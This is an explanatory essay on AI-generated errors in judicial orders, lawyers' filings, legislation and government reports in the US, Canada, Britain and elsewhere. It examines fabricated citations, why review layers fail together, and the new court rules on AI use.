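In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders after litigants pointed out errors. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that an intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, although Neals's policy and the intern's law school both forbade it. The resulting opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations.

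A clerk to Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations who had never joined the case, quoted phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

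Both judges said an early draft had reached the public record without the usual review. Their chambers' procedures called for several layers of checking, but nobody carried them out in these cases. Wingate (2025) noted in a footnote that his citation-checking software also contains AI, though he said his clerks verify its results.

The state's lawyers reported errors in Wingate's order within two days. He replaced it with a corrected version, but the news site Mississippi Today pointed out that month that the new version still cited a case that doesn't exist. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley asked him to explain. A year later, an appeal court cancelled a further order of his in the case and gave the case to another judge, partly because of these errors. Wingate had removed the original order from public view, so the court could read it only because the state's lawyers had attached a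 copy to a later motion. Four separate groups noticed or pursued the problem, but correcting it took 15 months.

A Canadian court may have made a similar mistake. In March 2026 La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case cited decisions that do not exist. The defendants, who lost more than $120 million, are appealing. National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed that AI was responsible. The same court has since set aside an arbitrator's award that rejected a claim for millions against a public health body. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it did so because the losing side showed that many of the authorities in the arbitrator's written reasons were not real.

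In most of these cases, someone on the losing side looked up the citations. This is a good check because losers have a strong motive to be thorough, but it depends on their having a lawyer. Quebec's judges don't have to disclose that they used AI. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) points out that a false citation is therefore the only reliable sign of AI use, and that the litigant's own lawyer has to find it. Mark Ciavarella's young defendants, more than half of whom had no lawyer, would have had little chance of finding a false citation.

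### English courts in 2026

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The Guardian reported the results on 26 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises them. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a junior solicitor quoted a statute that does not exist, and the judge read the chat logs to find out how this happened. A lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent precedent.

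By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. His tracker covers more than one year and includes suspected cases, so the two totals measure different things.

One of the English cases involved a failure of value more than an error of fact. A police officer investigating a serious assault gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it to write a victim personal statement (VPS) that would secure the highest sentence, "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep". These statements let victims tell the court in their own words how a crime has affected them. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare one this way, but it refused to hear the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence. Checking citations would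 not have caught the problem, because every fact in such a statement could be true and the judge would still be reading an AI-generated account of grief instead of the mother's own.

### Lawyers on both sides

An adversarial trial relies on each side wanting to expose the other's mistakes, much as Madison expected each branch of government to resist the others. This check failed in a case that Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, ruled on in June 2026. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over unpaid fees, and both sides had filed documents citing legal authorities that did not exist.

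Each side had two lawyers. The Mississippi Free Press (2026) reports that one lawyer on each side had relied on AI and the other had approved the result without checking the sources. Both lawyers who gave that approval said they didn't use AI in their own work. Legal Cheek (2026) notes that neither side had checked its AI's output before filing it. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* says the court tried to look up the authorities and couldn't find them. Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred the two who had used AI from her district's courts for two years.

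This incident comes closest to a common-mode failure. Four people had a duty to verify the citations, and two of them worked for a client who would have gained from discrediting the other two. All four failed for much the same reason. Each trusted someone or something else to have checked them. If Aycock's court had relied on an AI summary of the briefs, the last check might have failed too.

Both sides used AI carelessly, but the case doesn't show that a shared AI misled them. The city's lawyer used her firm's in-house software, and news reports have not named the other side's tool. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* quotes another lawyer's joke that two clients were in effect paying ChatGPT to argue with itself, but he was guessing which product the lawyers had used.

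Both sides could also file unchecked invented citations in the same case by chance. If each side's lawyers did this in one case in 200, independently of their opponents, both sides would do it in one case in 40,000. American federal courts receive roughly 300,000 civil cases a year, so this would happen seven or eight times a year. To show that the two sides' failures are correlated, researchers would need to know how often one side fails alone.

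Some judges now penalise lawyers who fail to point out an opponent's invented citations. Currier, who writes a blog on ethics and technology, quotes a report that judges in at least two cases refused to award such lawyers fees or other relief. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to check citations, though the threat of embarrassment hasn't always stopped them from submitting invented ones. Withers's lawyer apologised to Aycock in January 2026 and submitted more invented citations to a court in Louisiana two months later.

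### Legislators and government reports

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that spared residents the cost of replacing stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed only after it took effect that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. He said the council would not have considered it if he had told them earlier. The case is evidence that legislators use AI and can hide it, but not that AI writes bad laws, because nobody seems to have found anything wrong with the ordinance.

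The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan in 2025, to have AI draft new laws, track the effects of existing ones and suggest changes to them. The government expected to make laws 70 per cent faster. If the same system drafts a law and then judges how well it is working, it could repeat in the review a mistake it made in the drafting. The country has no elected parliament with the power to reject the result.

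In Britain, the evidence is mostly about style. The MP Tom Tugendhat complained to the House of Commons in 2025 that colleagues kept opening speeches with "I rise to speak", which he called a ChatGPT Americanism. The phrase had become much more common, but politicians copying each other may also explain the increase. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that year that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion.

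AI errors are easier to establish in official reports, where anyone can look up the sources.

| Document | What was wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's draft policy on phones in schools, 2024 | Cited studies that do not exist | Journalists |
| US "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, May 2025 | Cited at least seven studies that do not exist | Journalists |
| Deloitte's report for Australia on welfare penalties, July 2025 | Invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment | An academic |
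| West Midlands Police's evidence on visiting football fans, 2025 | Described a match that never took place | Journalists and MPs |

The evidence that AI caused these errors varies. Alaska's education commissioner admitted using it for a first draft. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid part of its fee, which was about A$440,000. The White House blamed formatting problems for the MAHA errors, but some footnote URLs contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds. The West Midlands chief constable first told MPs that his force had not used AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the imaginary match had come from Copilot.

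Outsiders found the errors in all four cases, after the officials responsible had approved the documents. In Alaska, the school board voted on a supposedly corrected version that still contained false references. The West Midlands evidence helped persuade a local safety committee to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Inspectors later blamed confirmation bias, because the force had looked mainly for material that supported a ban. The CIA made a similar mistake with the aluminium tubes, but in the West Midlands case an AI supplied the false evidence.

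Errors can also enter a file long before anyone makes a decision. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports warnings that software that records and writes up social workers' conversations is making their documents less reliable. A family court, and any court that hears an appeal, may later base a decision about a child on those documents.

### How few suppliers there are

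Copilot is available at several points in the justice system of England and Wales. An English police officer used it to write a victim's statement, a police force used it to collect evidence, and judges have it on their official computers. A judge might therefore use Copilot to summarise a statement that Copilot wrote, though the model behind it may have changed in between. No error is known to have arisen this way, but the police and the courts would have no particular reason to notice one.

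Other governments buy from the same companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for a dollar, Google offered its chatbot for 47 cents, and the House of Representatives began giving its staff Copilot. These deals make the assistants easy for officials to get but don't show which ones they use. Still, an assistant that comes free with the office software is likely to become the one everybody consults.

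### Use, error and joint failure

Judges and officials are known to use AI, although the exact share who do is uncertain. Surveys cover officials as well as judges. In one published in 2024, Jonathan Bright and colleagues found that 22 per cent of 938 British public-service workers already used generative AI in their jobs. The share is probably much higher now.

AI also causes errors in official work, as several judges and officials have admitted, but no one knows how often. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counted 138 Canadian decisions up to 13 April 2026 that flagged invented cases, seven of them in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first fifteen weeks of 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of the 138. Part of the yearly rise may have come from judges looking harder. Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée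 par l'IA*, gives a total of 284 judgments by November that noted faulty use of AI. In the United States, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally.

A count of errors is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Lawyers misquoted cases before AI existed, and nobody has measured whether judgments written with AI's help contain more mistakes in total than judgments written without it.

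The evidence that several layers of review fail together is much thinner. It consists of a few incidents, and in most of them people skipped the checks. Nobody has shown, in any public case, that a decision-maker and a reviewer separately consulted the same model and accepted the same mistake. This is only slightly reassuring, because a mistake that every layer missed would not be reported. Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch. If AI tools tended to recommend harsher sentences or to favour employers over workers, nobody could discover it by looking up a reference.

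Researchers could estimate how many invented citations go unnoticed with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose lawyers find 60 invented citations in a set of judgments, clerks working separately find 50, and 30 are on both lists. The clerks have found half of the lawyers' 60, so they have probably found about half of all the invented citations, which makes the total about 100. The two groups have found 80 of these, so about 20 remain. But if both groups check with the same AI tool, they will tend to miss the same citations. Their lists will then overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

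### Erosion or extra capacity

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that the damage goes well beyond individual errors, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the shared norms that guide a field such as law or journalism, which can adapt because people in the field question each other. They argue that AI weakens this ability to adapt in three ways. People who hand skilled work to a machine lose the expertise to judge its output. Automating a choice removes the moments when colleagues would have stopped to reflect or object. And people who consult a machine spend less time with each other, and so lose the trust that honest disagreement requires.

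If they are right about expertise, the checks described in this section will get worse over time even if AI makes fewer mistakes. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of them before they began using an AI aid, and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused the drop, and nobody has run a similar test on law clerks. Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, has raised the same worry about courts, that people will gradually lose the ability to tell whether a machine is wrong.

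On the other hand, many human checkers are already overwhelmed. Appeal courts give some cases very little time, and for years nobody read the figures that might have exposed Ciavarella. An AI that searched court statistics for judges who lock up unusual numbers of children could have flagged him much earlier. The 13 American judges interviewed for NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, all early adopters, named saving time as AI's main benefit. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* suggests that AI could help officials give people fuller and clearer reasons for decisions, but warns that a lazy official might let it make the decision too.

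Evidence of the extra capacity is mixed. In a British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, Copilot users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation at the business department found no sound evidence that it made staff more productive. AI also increases the amount of material that checkers have to read. The president of the Law Society in England told the Guardian that a three-page document from a lawyer can become 60 rambling pages when a litigant uses AI. If AI makes a document 20 times as long, a judge who uses AI to read twice as fast will still need ten times as long to read it.

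Hartzog and Silbey's prediction is too sweeping for their evidence, which consists more of arguments about how AI systems work than of measurements of institutions that adopted them. Courts have also shown some of the adaptability that they say AI destroys. Opposing lawyers and reporters noticed the bad orders, and the judges changed their procedures. Hartzog and Silbey's second mechanism, the loss of moments of doubt, is still the most plausible threat to institutions' ability to correct errors. When a clerk writes a memo by hand, she may find that the argument doesn't work and tell the judge. An AI that drafts the memo in a minute removes that opportunity, even if every citation is real. Institutions would then correct fewer failures of values as well as fewer factual and legal mistakes, because someone who has to write out the reasons for a harsh decision may come to doubt that it is right.

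### What the rules protect

Most of the new rules concern accuracy. After Grassley's questions, Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of all cases cited, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals put his ban on AI in drafting into writing. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes critics who think judges would gain more by embracing the technology. Wingate's remedy seems better suited to the problem than Neals's, because Neals's intern broke an existing policy against AI, whereas requiring printed copies would expose citations to cases that don't exist.

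The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 tells judges to verify AI output, cautions them against delegating decisions to AI, and leaves them to consider whether to disclose its use. Quebec's courts issued stricter guidelines in September 2026, though these are only recommendations. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), judges may use AI to polish or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, reason about the law or draft the reasons for a decision. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports a lawyer's complaint that the guidelines don't explain how to use the technology properly.

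*Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the official announcement from the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, lists judicial independence among the values that the guidelines protect. Lawyers use that phrase to mean freedom from pressure by governments and litigants. Judges can also be independent in the sense that they don't tend to make the same errors, and two judges whom nobody has pressured can lose that independence by consulting the same chatbot. Quebec's ban on AI reasoning happens to protect both kinds, if judges obey it. The court's earlier pilot put the first kind at some risk because its AI assistants ran on the justice ministry's systems, although the ministry had no access to the conversations.

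In July 2026, *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reported that a trial had stopped because the complainant had prepared for it with AI-generated documents. In October the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact in civil cases declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements. This would protect the independence of evidence, since two witnesses' agreement means much less if one chatbot has filled the gaps in both accounts.

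New York's approach is more limited. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes a bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November. The bill would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", and the state's judicial conduct commission would decide how far the judge was to blame and whether the error affected the outcome. It would not penalize a judge who let an AI decide a case but cited only real precedents. New York's court system also requires its employees to complete training and choose from a list of approved AI tools. The list keeps out some bad products, but a shorter list makes it more likely that a trial judge's clerk and an appeal judge's clerk will use the same tool.
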